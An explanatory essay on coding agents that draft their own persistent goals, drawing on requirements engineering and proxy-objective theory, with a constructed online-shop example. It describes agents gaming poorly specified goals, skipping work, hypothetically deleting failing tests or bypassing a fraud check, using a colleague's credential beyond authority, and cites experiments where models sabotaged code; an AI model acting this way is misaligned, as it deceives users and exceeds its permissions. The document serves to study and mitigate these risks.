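# When coding agents write their own goals: risks and checks after requirements gathering

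## How a coding agent comes to write its own goal

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next action. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used examples. Since the spring of 2026, both have had a goal mode, in which the agent works toward one lasting objective without waiting for user input. OpenAI promised work that would continue "even across hours or days" when it announced the general release of its version, in a post reprinted by the Japanese technology publisher gihyo.jp (2026).

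The user can write that objective, or the agent can write it, usually after asking the user some questions. The goal text is the wording that the tool then stores as the agent's persistent objective and as the condition for being finished. If the agent drafted the goal text, it is a self-written goal. The goal text is a means to the purpose, which is the outcome the user wants.

A text can be clear and still miss its purpose. Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it, knew this long before language models could write code. One family of their methods, goal-oriented requirements engineering (GORE), derives software requirements from the goals they serve and checks them against those goals. Requirements engineers developed GORE for requirements that people write, but the same checks apply to a goal that a coding agent writes for itself. There is more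 reason to run them when nobody will be watching the agent work.

### From a request to a goal

The path to an unattended run has six steps: a request, an interview, a draft, a tool call that sets the goal, repeated turns of work, and a stop.

OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes the simpler cycle that Codex follows without goal mode. The user sends a prompt. Codex calls the model, performs the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels. A turn is the work from the user's message until the agent hands back control, after which it waits for the user.

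A user's first request to a coding agent is often incomplete because the user hasn't worked out the details. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends that a prompt state what to change, which files and documents matter, what constraints apply, and what must be true before the task counts as done. It suggests that users with only a rough idea ask Codex to question them first and challenge their assumptions until the idea is concrete enough to build. Codex also has a plan mode, in which it gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it implements anything. OpenAI's *Codex app commands* presents plan mode as a way for users to define a goal with Codex before they set it.

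For goals that are hard to define up front, OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to interview the user and draft a goal with clear success criteria. *Follow a goal*, an OpenAI guide to long-running work, describes a shorter method in which the user discusses what to build, then asks Codex to set the goal directly and start working. This method has no step for the user to read the draft before work begins. The user can display the current goal by typing `/goal` with nothing after it, but only once Codex has started working.

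Codex sets a goal by calling a tool named `create_goal`. A tool call is a structured request that the model produces and the surrounding program carries out. *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026), a set of notes on the April 2026 design, reports that the tool takes the objective and, optionally, a limit on how much text the model may process. The tool's description instructs the model to create a goal only on an explicit request, from the user or from standing instructions, and not to infer goals from ordinary tasks. The user therefore asks for a goal, and the agent words it.

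Engineers at Trail of Bits, a security firm, work this way as a matter of routine. They use Codex to hunt for bugs in open-source software under Patch the Planet, a joint project with OpenAI. In Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* they recommend that everyone let Codex set its own goals by tool call, and report that they rarely type the command themselves. Their argument is that Codex can turn a threat model, a file describing which attacks count, into testable success criteria. The result tends to be tighter than what they would write cold, and it takes a fraction of the time. (They also have Codex search each draft for loopholes.)

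In one example, Codex expanded an engineer's 30-word request into a goal of about 170 words. The engineer had asked for a goal to find a single critical flaw in the software package kubernetes-client that a remote attacker could exploit under a normal configuration. Codex's version lists the kinds of code to examine first, excludes any finding that depends on the attacker already controlling local settings or credentials, requires a search for duplicates and a minimal proof before a finding counts, and ends the run after one valid issue. These clauses all look sensible, and a security engineer could check them in a minute or two. But each is also a decision about what the run will and won't look for, and the engineer's request contained few of those decisions. The threat model file may have supplied some of the others.

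Trail of Bits bases its recommendation on working experience, and its partner in the project makes Codex. The engineers did not compare goals Codex wrote with goals people wrote for the same task. Their account is good evidence that skilled users already rely on goals the agent writes, but weaker evidence that those goals are better. The engineers also know exactly what a valid bug looks like.

### What the goal text controls

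OpenAI released goal mode as an experimental feature in version 0.128.0 of Codex CLI, the command-line form of Codex. Willison (2026) recorded the release on 30 April 2026 in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* and described it as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", programmers' name for running an agent on the same task repeatedly until it finishes. Vaughan's *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* cites OpenAI's changelog to date the general release to version 0.133.0 on 21 May. Anthropic released its own `/goal` command between those dates. *What's new*, the official weekly digest for Claude Code, lists it under 11–15 May, in versions 2.1.139 to 2.1.142.

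OpenAI explains that the text of a Codex goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, so Codex uses it to decide what to do next and whether it has finished.

The source code is public, and *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of it by 60ke from June 2026, traces what happens when a turn ends. If the goal is still active, no user message is waiting and the agent is not in plan mode, the program starts another turn by itself. That turn opens with a hidden message repeating the goal text and giving the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) used and remaining. The message also instructs the model to keep the whole objective intact and not to redefine success around an easier task. Before declaring the goal achieved, the model has to derive concrete requirements from the objective and verify them against the current state of the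 project.

The hidden message labels the objective as user-provided data. When Codex drafted the objective, that label is only partly accurate, because the model wrote the text, although the user asked for a goal and may have approved this one.

The model derives those "concrete requirements" from the goal text, not from the interview. The interview may still be in the thread, which is the Codex documentation's term for a single session with all its messages, and the agent may well take account of something the user said there, but the completion criteria don't require it to. In long jobs, the thread also outgrows the amount of text that the model can take in at once. OpenAI explains that Codex then compacts the thread by summarizing the relevant information and discarding details that seem less relevant.

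The model also cannot fix the wording later. Codex gives it three goal tools. One creates a goal but fails if the thread already has one, another reads the goal, and the third changes its status, but only to "complete" or "blocked". Vaughan (2026) points out in *Goal Mode* that only the user can pause, resume or clear a goal, or adjust its budget. The original wording therefore stays until the user edits or replaces it.

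Claude Code has a similar feature, described in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The user types a condition after the command, which immediately starts a turn with that condition as the instruction. After each turn, a separate, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation and decides whether the condition holds, doesn't hold yet, or never can. In Codex, the model doing the work makes that decision. A self-written goal takes one more human step in Claude Code than in Codex, because the user has to copy Claude's draft from the conversation into the command.

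Both products cap the goal text at 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 English words. For longer instructions, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* recommends putting the details in a file and referring to that file in the goal. One of OpenAI's sample goals begins with "Implement PLAN.md". Anyone checking such a goal has to read the plan as well.

The products differ more in how they limit a run. A Codex goal can have a token budget. 60ke found that when the budget runs out, the program marks the goal as budget-limited and instructs the model to start no new substantive work, summarize its progress and leave the user with a clear next step. According to Vaughan, since June 2026 users can also set a token budget for runs in Codex's configuration file, and by default the model gets a reminder after using each tenth of it. A limit is useful because one run can use most of a user's allowance.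 Vaughan cites a user whose 12-hour goal consumed more than 70% of a week's allowance on OpenAI's Pro plan. In Claude Code, the limit is a clause in the goal text itself, such as "or stop after 20 turns", so a user who lets Claude write the condition also lets it choose the limit or leave it out.

Codex users can pause, resume or clear a goal at any time, and in the app they can edit its text. In the April design that erbanku describes, reopening a thread reactivated a paused goal. Vaughan reports that Codex now restores the goal in its last known state, so a paused goal stays paused. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code automatically retries up to three times after a dropped connection, then pauses the goal. It pauses the goal immediately when it hits a rate limit and clears it when the credit balance runs out. When the user reopens a session, Claude Code restores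 an active goal but resets its turn count, timer and baseline for token spending.

A run can end without success in several ways. In Codex, the model may declare itself blocked, but its instructions allow this only after the same condition has blocked it for at least three consecutive turns. To guard against an agent that talks without working, Codex skips the next automatic turn if the last one included no tool calls, and Claude Code returns control to the user after several such turns, leaving the goal set. Setting a goal in Claude Code doesn't widen the agent's permissions. For the agent to run unattended, the user has to switch on auto mode, which approves its tool calls.

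Some of these details will soon be out of date. Codex CLI had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*. The Releasebot entries from late October to mid-November list no change to goal mode, but the hidden message that 60ke read in June may have been reworded since.

### A constructed example: the slow checkout

The case that follows is a constructed one, with an invented shop and invented numbers. An online shop handles 10,000 checkouts a day, counting the ones that customers start and then abandon. Its owner asks a coding agent for help, and states six things in the interview:

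- Abandonment must fall from 12% to 8%.
- The 95th-percentile response time must fall from 900 milliseconds to under 300.
- The payment provider stays.
- The existing tests pass.
- The shop charges nobody twice.
- The shop confirms no order before its fraud check clears.

Cutting the abandonment rate from 12% to 8% would reduce abandoned checkouts from 1,200 to 800 a day, so the owner is hoping for 400 more finished checkouts every day. The 95th-percentile response time is the time within which 95% of responses arrive. If each checkout counts as one response, the target sets no limit on how long the slowest 500 each day can take.

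The agent drafts this goal text and sets it:

```text
Reduce the 95th-percentile response time of the checkout from 900 ms to under 300 ms. Keep the current payment provider. All existing tests must pass.
```

The text is well drafted by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI asks for a specific outcome, a measurable target or test criteria, and its example is a goal to bring a home page's time to interactive below one second. In its guide to long-running work, OpenAI adds that a goal should define what Codex shouldn't change. The text has all of that, but it omits the abandonment target, which was the reason for the job, and the rules on double charges and fraud checks. The text is only 150 characters long, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

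### Goals, requirements and domain assumptions

GORE has precise terms for what was missing. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001), a survey of the field, defines a goal as an objective that the system under consideration should achieve. A goal states how things ought to be, at any level of detail. For a railway, "serve more passengers" is a goal, and so is delivering an acceleration command to a train on time.

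KAOS, the GORE method that van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed, also sorts goals by the behaviour they require. An "achieve" goal requires that something eventually becomes true, such as abandonment at 8%. A "maintain" goal requires that something stays true, as with the payment provider. An "avoid" goal requires that something never happens, such as double charges. The shop's goal text has one achieve goal and two maintain goals, but it omits both of the owner's avoid goals.

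In van Lamsweerde's definition, the system includes the software and the people, devices and other programs around it. He calls every active part of the system an "agent", a usage that predates coding agents, so a customer with a shopping basket is an agent too. A high-level goal usually needs several agents to cooperate. A goal that a single agent within the software can be responsible for is a requirement. If the goal falls to a single agent outside the software, it is an assumption, because the software can't enforce it and can only rely on things like regulations or the laws of physics. The shop's software can be responsible for keeping response time under 300 milliseconds, but not for keeping abandonment at 8%, because that also depends on what customers do.

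To get from one to the other, the engineer needs domain assumptions, statements about the world that must be true for the requirement to achieve its purpose. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in the field, gave this relationship its best-known form in the 1990s. It goes by the name of the satisfaction argument:

S, D ⊨ R

Here S is the specification, which describes what the software will do, D is the set of domain assumptions, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", which is to say that R is true in every situation where S and D are both true. Zave and Jackson use "requirement" for the condition that people want in the world, which van Lamsweerde would call a goal. His "requirements" are demands on the software alone, which belong to their specification. Van Lamsweerde states the same relation as a test of completeness, by which a specification is complete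 with respect to a set of goals if one can prove, given the known properties of the domain, that it achieves them all. He also gives a test of pertinence, by which a requirement belongs in the document only if the proof of at least one goal uses it.

For the shop, S is the goal text and R is the fall in abandonment from 12% to 8%. To get from S to R, the argument needs a premise something like this: slow responses cause at least 400 of the 1,200 abandoned checkouts each day, and customers who no longer face that delay will go on to pay. Nobody in the example stated this premise, so nobody checked it. It may be true, but if most of those customers leave when they see the delivery charge, the agent can meet every word of its goal text and abandonment will still be 12%.

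The same argument applies to the other omissions. Suppose R is the rule against double charges. Only the goal's clause about existing tests bears on R, and it entails R only if some existing test would fail whenever the shop charged a customer twice. The owner or the agent could find out whether such a test exists by reading the test suite.

Outside formal specifications, a satisfaction argument is rarely a proof, but writing one down exposes missing premises so that someone can dispute them. GORE offers three ways to test the argument. Goal refinement replaces a goal with subgoals that together guarantee it, given the domain assumptions, so a gap shows up as a missing subgoal or an assumption that nobody believes. Obstacle analysis identifies possible conditions under which a goal would fail. Conflict detection identifies circumstances in which several goals cannot all hold.

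Van Lamsweerde's examples are trains and cash machines, and the requirements come from human analysts working with stakeholders. The logic of the satisfaction argument doesn't depend on who wrote the specification. But experience with human analysts can't establish how often these methods catch mistakes in a goal text drafted by a language model, so that has to be measured.

### Drift in writing and drift during the run

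An agent's work can diverge from the user's intent at two points. Drift in writing happens before the run, when the goal text differs from the intent. The shop's missing fraud rule is an example. Drift during the run happens after work has begun, when the agent departs from the goal text or the intent. If the agent deleted a failing test five hours in so that the rest of the suite would pass, that would be drift during the run, because the goal text requires the existing tests to pass.

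The instructions in Codex's hidden message address drift during the run by holding the model to the full objective and telling it not to settle for something smaller. In the shop's case, they would hold it to 300 milliseconds, the current payment provider and the existing tests on every turn, but they would not protect the fraud check. A run that follows the goal exactly still reproduces any drift already in the text. Trail of Bits' engineers have found much the same in practice, observing that goal mode pursues whatever outcome it receives, so the wording determines most of the run before the model starts.

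Afterwards it can be hard to tell which kind of drift occurred. Vaughan describes runs in which the agent filled the gaps in a vague objective with its own assumptions, which compounded even though every step looked reasonable. The problem appeared during the run but came from gaps that were in the text from the start. Vaughan relies here on community reports, including one from someone who could not easily verify the changes made in a run of more than 15 hours. These reports concern vague objectives, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Vaughan notes that a run of that length can touch hundreds of files. The goal text has at most 4,000 characters, plus any files it points to, and the user can read it before the agent changes anything.

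## What changes when the agent rather than the user writes the goal

Users who write their own goals forget things, but they know what they want at the time. An agent has only what the user told it and what it has read in the project's files, and it brings habits from its training, so its draft can go wrong in more ways. The agent may misunderstand the user. It may understand the user but write down a measurable stand-in for what they want. Or its own tendencies, such as favoring work that is easy to do or check, may shape the goal.

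Any of these can leave the same clause out of the goal. In the slow-checkout example, the owner wanted abandonment to fall from 12% to 8%, and the agent wrote a goal about response time. The agent may have taken the abandonment figure for background. It may have chosen response time because it can measure that in a minute on a test server, whereas measuring abandonment takes days of real customers. Or it may tend to write goals that it can finish. The owner can't tell which from the goal text, and the remedies differ. One more question to the owner would clear up a misunderstanding. Writing down the domain assumption that faster pages keep customers would show that response time is a stand-in for abandonment. If the agent tends to write goals it can finish, asking it to check its own draft is a weaker remedy, because the same model does the checking.

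### Evidence for each source of error

The nearest evidence on misunderstanding comes from a goal that a person wrote. Tyler Schultz used a Codex goal to move a program from Python to Rust. He didn't describe the module structure he wanted or mention that the Rust code didn't have to follow the Python layout. After seven or eight hours, he had a single file of nearly 30,000 lines. He stopped the run, reorganized the code and resumed with clearer constraints. His story is evidence of the trouble an omission can cause, but not of how often agents leave out such details. An agent interviewing Schultz might have asked about the layout, or it might have overlooked it, as he did.

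*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a way to separate what a user asked for from what an agent added. The project simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, and to grade a replay of a session it needs a statement of what the user wanted. The grader must read all the user's messages before looking at what the agent did. Each clause of the statement is then marked "Asked" if the user asked for it in a message, or "Required" if something the user asked for can't hold without it. The statement leaves out tests, refactoring and documentation that the agent added on its own, even if the user accepted them.

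The same marking would work on a self-written goal, but the check also has to go from the user's messages to the goal, to catch omissions. All three clauses of the shop's goal text would be marked "Asked", so a check for unrequested additions would find no problems. But three of the six things the owner said have no matching clause.

The evidence on stand-ins is better, though it too concerns goals in which people chose the measure. Trail of Bits had Codex look for bugs in zlib, a compression library, by fuzzing it, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. Codex kept returning to the areas it had found first, so the engineers added a coverage requirement to the goal to make it reach the rest of the code. Codex then pursued coverage, and its bug hunting became lacklustre. The engineers solved this by removing coverage from the goal, having Codex pick the five most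 promising parts of the codebase, and running a separate session on each, plus one that could search anywhere.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of agents that write the logic of video games, guards against the same mistake by forbidding its task writers to tell an agent to "iterate until the preview passes", because that equates passing one example with finishing the job and invites a minimal solution. This is a design rule, not a measurement, but it shows how harmless a stand-in can look. OpenAI's advice to give a goal a measurable target also encourages stand-ins, because an agent that follows it will look for something to measure even if the purpose can't be measured before the run ends.

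The agent's own tendencies are the hardest of the three to document. Trail of Bits noticed that Codex tends to skip parts of a codebase even when an engineer asks it to read everything, and built a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read. A contributor to *Experimenting with Codex deciding its own next steps*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, complains that the model took the shortest path to satisfy poorly defined goal criteria. More generally, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data when acting as autonomous agents in experimental scenarios.

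These observations all concern agents working on a task that already exists, so they don't cover how agents draft goals. Because the same model does both, it's reasonable to suspect that a model that takes shortcuts in its work also writes goals with shortcuts in them. A model that tends to make changes nobody requested might instead write a goal that is too broad. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a test for this tendency in coding models, in which the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow.

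### The user-provided label

Once the agent has set a goal, Codex treats it as the user's. Willison noted at the release that the feature seemed to consist mainly of two prompt files. 60ke reproduces one of them, `continuation.md`, from OpenAI's public repository. Codex uses this file for the hidden message that opens each automatic turn. The message includes the sentence "The objective below is user-provided data" and instructs the model to treat the objective as the task to pursue, "not as higher-priority instructions", and to "Keep the full objective intact." Codex sends the message in the user's role, the same channel that carries the user's own messages.

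The label makes sense as a security measure. A user may paste in a goal from anywhere, and a sentence buried in it shouldn't override the rules that OpenAI or an employer has set, so the label ranks the goal below those rules. But when the model writes the goal, the label also raises the model's own words to the rank of the user's.

Codex doesn't record who wrote a goal, so it can't label the goal more accurately. The stored goal that 60ke describes has eight fields, including the objective, its status, the token budget and two timestamps, but none for the author. The database table in erbanku's notes on the April design has no author column either. Codex does send a different message after a user edits the goal, stating that the user edited it and that the new objective replaces the old one.

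Other software distinguishes automatic messages from the user's. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often persistent agents break rules, also prompts its agents automatically to keep them working. Its system prompt tells the model that messages opening with a certain marker line come from the software, not the user. The automatic message then tells the model to reread the user's request and keep going, whereas Codex supplies a restatement that the model may have written itself.

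### Why the safeguards protect only the text

Codex doesn't let the model reword a goal after setting it. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, a reading of the source code, defends this rule because a long-running task becomes unsafe if the model can freely rewrite its own contract. The rule does stop an agent from changing "under 300 ms" to "under 600 ms" when the work gets hard. But this defense rests on the assumption that the user wrote the goal. When the model writes the goal itself, Codex locks the model's draft.

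Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that "alignment" is a relation between two things, so one has to ask what is aligned with what. Codex's safeguards align the run with the goal text, but almost nothing in the continuation message addresses whether that text matches the user's intent. The closest it comes is an instruction to make progress toward "the real requested end state". This might lead a model to return to the original request, but the message's completion audit is still based on the objective.

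Suppose the shop's agent discovers after twenty turns that the fraud check takes 350 of the checkout's 900 milliseconds. Running the check after confirming orders would bring the checkout much closer to its target. The owner ruled this out in the interview, but Codex may have dropped that remark when it compacted the thread, and OpenAI has found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Every turn, the continuation message gives the agent a reason to move the fraud check without mentioning that the owner ruled it out.

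### What happens to the attributes a goal omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical result about objectives that leave out some of what a person cares about. It models a person whose utility rises whenever any of L attributes of the world rises. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold at once, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot improves the proxy step by step, and in the long run raises it as high as the constraint allows.

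Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. For every utility level u, the states that are both feasible and worth at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided some missing attribute has a low enough minimum. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell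 construct a proxy that a robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to some fixed level or higher.

A simplified version of the shop, with invented numbers, shows the mechanism. The shop has 4 points to divide between speed and fraud protection. At 0 points of speed, slow pages cost the shop $1,600 a day. Each added point halves that loss, and each point removed doubles it. Fraud losses depend on protection in the same way. The agent can push protection below zero by removing existing safeguards and putting the freed points into speed. The owner wants to minimize the total loss, but the goal text mentions only speed.

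| Speed | Protection | Lost to slow pages | Lost to fraud | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $1,600 | $100 | $1,700 |
| 2 | 2 | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| 4 | 0 | $100 | $1,600 | $1,700 |
| 6 | −2 | $25 | $6,400 | $6,425 |

At the start, speed is the right thing to ask for, because a small amount of budget does 16 times as much good when spent on speed as on protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term "sensitivity" for the change in utility from a given use of resources. When speed and protection are at 2 points each, their sensitivities are equal. Every step after that does net harm, although the agent's own measure keeps improving. How badly the run ends depends on how low protection can go. If it can't go below 0, the owner is back at $1,700. If it can go to −2, the loss is $6,425, and each further point roughly doubles the loss.

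The theorem doesn't transfer directly to coding goals. It assumes a robot that increases its proxy as far as possible, whereas "under 300 ms" has a stopping point. The owner benefits greatly if that target corresponds to 2 points of speed, but if it corresponds to 6, the agent meets the target while the shop loses nearly four times as much as before. Nobody can tell which from the goal text, because it omits the attribute that determines the answer. The trade-off also arises only once the budget is fully used, so an agent can speed up the checkout by deleting a redundant database query without weakening the fraud check.

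Stopping early is no guarantee either. In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the robot sacrifices a great deal of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. One remedy they propose is to make the robot hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to enforce when the attributes are many and unknown. The other is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity. That guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. When an agent runs unattended on a fixed goal text, nobody makes those revisions.

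The proofs work the same way whoever chose the attributes, but the remedy changes because it depends on knowing what the user cares about most at that moment. Users can consult their own preferences, but an agent has to infer them from an interview.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats gaps like these as normal rather than as design mistakes. People who draft contracts often leave gaps on purpose, expecting an adjudicator with better information to fill them later. In Codex, the model that wrote the goal is also the adjudicator, because it decides at the completion audit what the goal requires. Claude Code's separate evaluator is closer to a third party, although Claude may also have drafted the condition the evaluator judges.

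### The goal as evidence of what the user wants

A cautious agent could treat the written objective as a clue to the intended one, not as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes this approach for robots. Designers usually write a reward function, a rule that scores a robot's behaviour, with particular situations in mind. The robot should therefore infer what the designer wanted from both the reward function and the situations it was written for.

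Call the true reward w\*, the written one w̃, and the environment that the designer had in mind M̃. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by the true standard, in that environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path that the robot takes in M̃ when it plans with the written reward, and φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as how much grass it crosses. The expectation E is then the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β stands for how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one:

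P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for maps of dirt and grass, and the robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot using the method infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's maps, so the written reward gives no information about lava. It then plans for the worst case and goes around. This worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, and less well when a classifier had first sorted the unfamiliar terrain into known types. A robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

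How much a written goal reveals about what the user wants depends on who wrote it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the designer who selects the proxy reward implicitly knows the true reward. An agent drafting a goal for a user lacks that knowledge. Any information about the user in its draft came from the interview or the project's files, so anyone who still has those learns nothing more about the user from the draft.

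The danger arises when the interview is no longer available but the agent's goal is still labelled as the user's. Suppose that before reading the shop's goal text, a model thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner insists on fraud clearance before confirming an order. It also assumes that an owner who insisted on this would leave it out of a goal only 10% of the time, while an owner who didn't care would always leave it out. If the model believes the label, it treats the agent's omission as evidence that the owner doesn't care, and the probability falls to about 9%. If it knows that an agent wrote the text and drops such rules whatever the owner wants, the probability stays at 50%.

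The owner's approval of the draft would be evidence, but how strong depends on how carefully the owner reads it. If an owner who insists on the rule would notice its absence four times in ten, approval lowers the probability that the owner insists on it from 50% to about 38%. If the owner approves every draft unread, the probability stays at 50%. These numbers are invented, the theory concerns reward functions rather than English sentences, and Codex's model doesn't necessarily reason this way. But any reader of a goal, human or machine, will draw some conclusion from what it leaves out, and that conclusion will be wrong if the reader is mistaken about who wrote the goal.

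### Whether the agent may write the better goal

Users can write bad goals, and an agent that has interviewed the user properly may well write better ones. Schultz wrote his vague goal without an agent's help. Among the worst goals that Trail of Bits saw in its bug-hunting project was "find bugs in [X]", which didn't define when the work was done, so the model kept running and reported bugs with no real-world impact. An agent can also have information that the user lacks, such as how the code is laid out and how the goal's wording could be satisfied without doing the intended work. Trail of Bits says that the model is often the first to spot those loopholes.

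A goal can be better because it is easier to check or because it is closer to the user's purpose, and the evidence for agents' drafts is mostly about ease of checking. More detail can also make a goal worse. Trail of Bits gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, and Codex found none. After the engineers cut the input to one sentence describing the class of bug, it found many, of which they reported nine. An agent that expands every short request into a long one could narrow a search in the same way, even though the longer request would look more professional.

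The engineers also gave Codex a written threat model for almost every goal, and they conclude that writing a good prompt depends on knowing exactly what you're looking for. So the reply is strongest where somebody has already written the purpose down and an expert will read the draft, and weakest for users who ask the agent to draft the goal because they can't yet say what they want. An experiment to settle this would have agents and users write goals for the same tasks, run both sets, and grade the results against what the users wanted rather than against either goal text. *SWE-WhatIf*'s method of building a target from the user's messages alone would be a reasonable way to set the grading standard.

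### Specifying authority apart from the task

A goal defines what to achieve but not necessarily what the agent may do along the way, and agents can confuse the two. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission they did not have. In one scenario from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the user asks the agent to push code and open a request for review, the system rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. Using that credential would complete the task, but the user never authorized the agent to act as the colleague.

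Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose writing such permissions down as requirements in their own right. They complain that developers now bury these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. Their Agentic Delegation Policy has six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution. The authority part sorts actions into three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions without review, needs human approval before taking advisory actions it proposes, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. In their hospital example, an agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign a discharge order.

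The purpose part must also include stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts or a deadline, because Arora and colleagues regard "keep trying" as a requirements decision that somebody should make deliberately. They note that existing goal models, including KAOS, have no constructs for tiered permissions or approvals. The proposal has not yet been tested on real systems, though two senior practitioners advised on it and the paper illustrates it with two worked examples.

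For the shop, a short policy would be enough. The agent may edit code on a separate branch and run tests. It may propose changes to the payment or fraud code, but the owner has to approve them. It must never charge a real card or release code to customers. Under this policy, the proposal to confirm orders before the fraud check would need the owner's approval, even though the goal text contains nothing about fraud.

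Claude Code already keeps part of this separation, since setting a goal doesn't change the agent's permissions. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to put exclusions and human approval points in the goal itself, along with the deliverable and the checks. That is sensible when the user writes the goal, but when the agent writes it, the agent also drafts some of the limits on its own authority and may leave one out. A policy that the owner writes once and applies to every run avoids this problem, though it can't correct a mistake about the purpose. For example, an agent that respected every tier could still make the checkout faster and leave abandonment at 12%.

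## Interviewing the user: what is asked, what is said and what reaches the goal

A goal that a coding agent writes for itself depends heavily on its interview with the user. A requirement can get lost if the agent never asks about it, misunderstands the answer, or leaves the answer out of the goal. Recent experiments have measured how much coding agents fail to ask about and how much they misunderstand. The closest evidence on what they leave out of the goal comes from models that extracted goals from interviews between people.

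In an interview, the agent inspects the repository (the project's stored files), finds what the request leaves open, asks the user about it, records the answers, and decides when to stop.

### Inspecting the repository and finding the gaps

An agent that inspects the files first can ask fewer questions. If it has read the shop's checkout code, it needn't ask which payment provider the shop uses. It still has to ask whether that provider must stay, because the code shows only what the software does today. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents interview a simulated client before building software, and instructed the agents to treat existing behaviour as evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants.

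Some gaps aren't worth asking the user about. *CONTRA* (2026) generates programs under alternative answers to a possible question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, this gave the best balance between asking needed questions and avoiding needless ones for all four agents tested. Models left to decide for themselves often missed necessary questions. An agent can't build several checkouts for every question it considers, but as a rule of thumb, a question is worth the user's time if a different answer would change the code or what counts as finished.

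That rule only helps sort questions someone has already thought of. *RealSWE* (2026) recommends starting with the desired behaviour for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature.

Agents often ask questions without noticing that the user's instruction is mistaken. In *BASIS* (2026), experienced software engineers examined recorded coding sessions in which the instruction didn't match what the project needed. The agents followed the instruction literally in about 47% of these cases. In another 34% they asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken framing, and in only 19% did they recognize the mismatch and act on it. An agent that asks the shop's owner whether to aim for 300 or 250 milliseconds is asking a clear question but still assumes that speed is the problem.

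### Too few questions, too many, and leading ones

Agents that decide for themselves when to ask tend to ask too little or about the wrong things. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the best agent obtained 44.3% of the facts available only from the user. A separate clarification phase raised that figure and task success, but also produced more needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) counted 609 questions from agents that operate computers for simulated users. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated.

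Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, tested how well Codex and Claude Code turned 50 short engineering briefs, each describing a mechanical part, into formal specifications. When Codex couldn't ask questions, it got 44 of the 50 right and delivered six wrong specifications as finished. In five of those, it had guessed at a missing fact, and in the sixth it had added a feature nobody requested. All six passed the system's automatic checks, which could test whether a specification was workable but not whether it was the one the engineer wanted.

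When Codex could ask questions, it got all 50 right, but 45 of its 59 questions were about briefs that were already complete. Claude Code asked seven questions and got 46 right. Two of its four errors were guesses that a question would have prevented, and the other two were mixed-up units. A program that had the reference facts answered the questions, so Codex's perfect score is an upper limit on what to expect when it works with engineers.

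A program also answers the 59th question as carefully as the first. A tired shop owner may start typing "yes" to everything, so the record shows agreement the owner didn't mean. Yang and Wang left tests with people for later, so their experiment doesn't show how many questions a user will tolerate.

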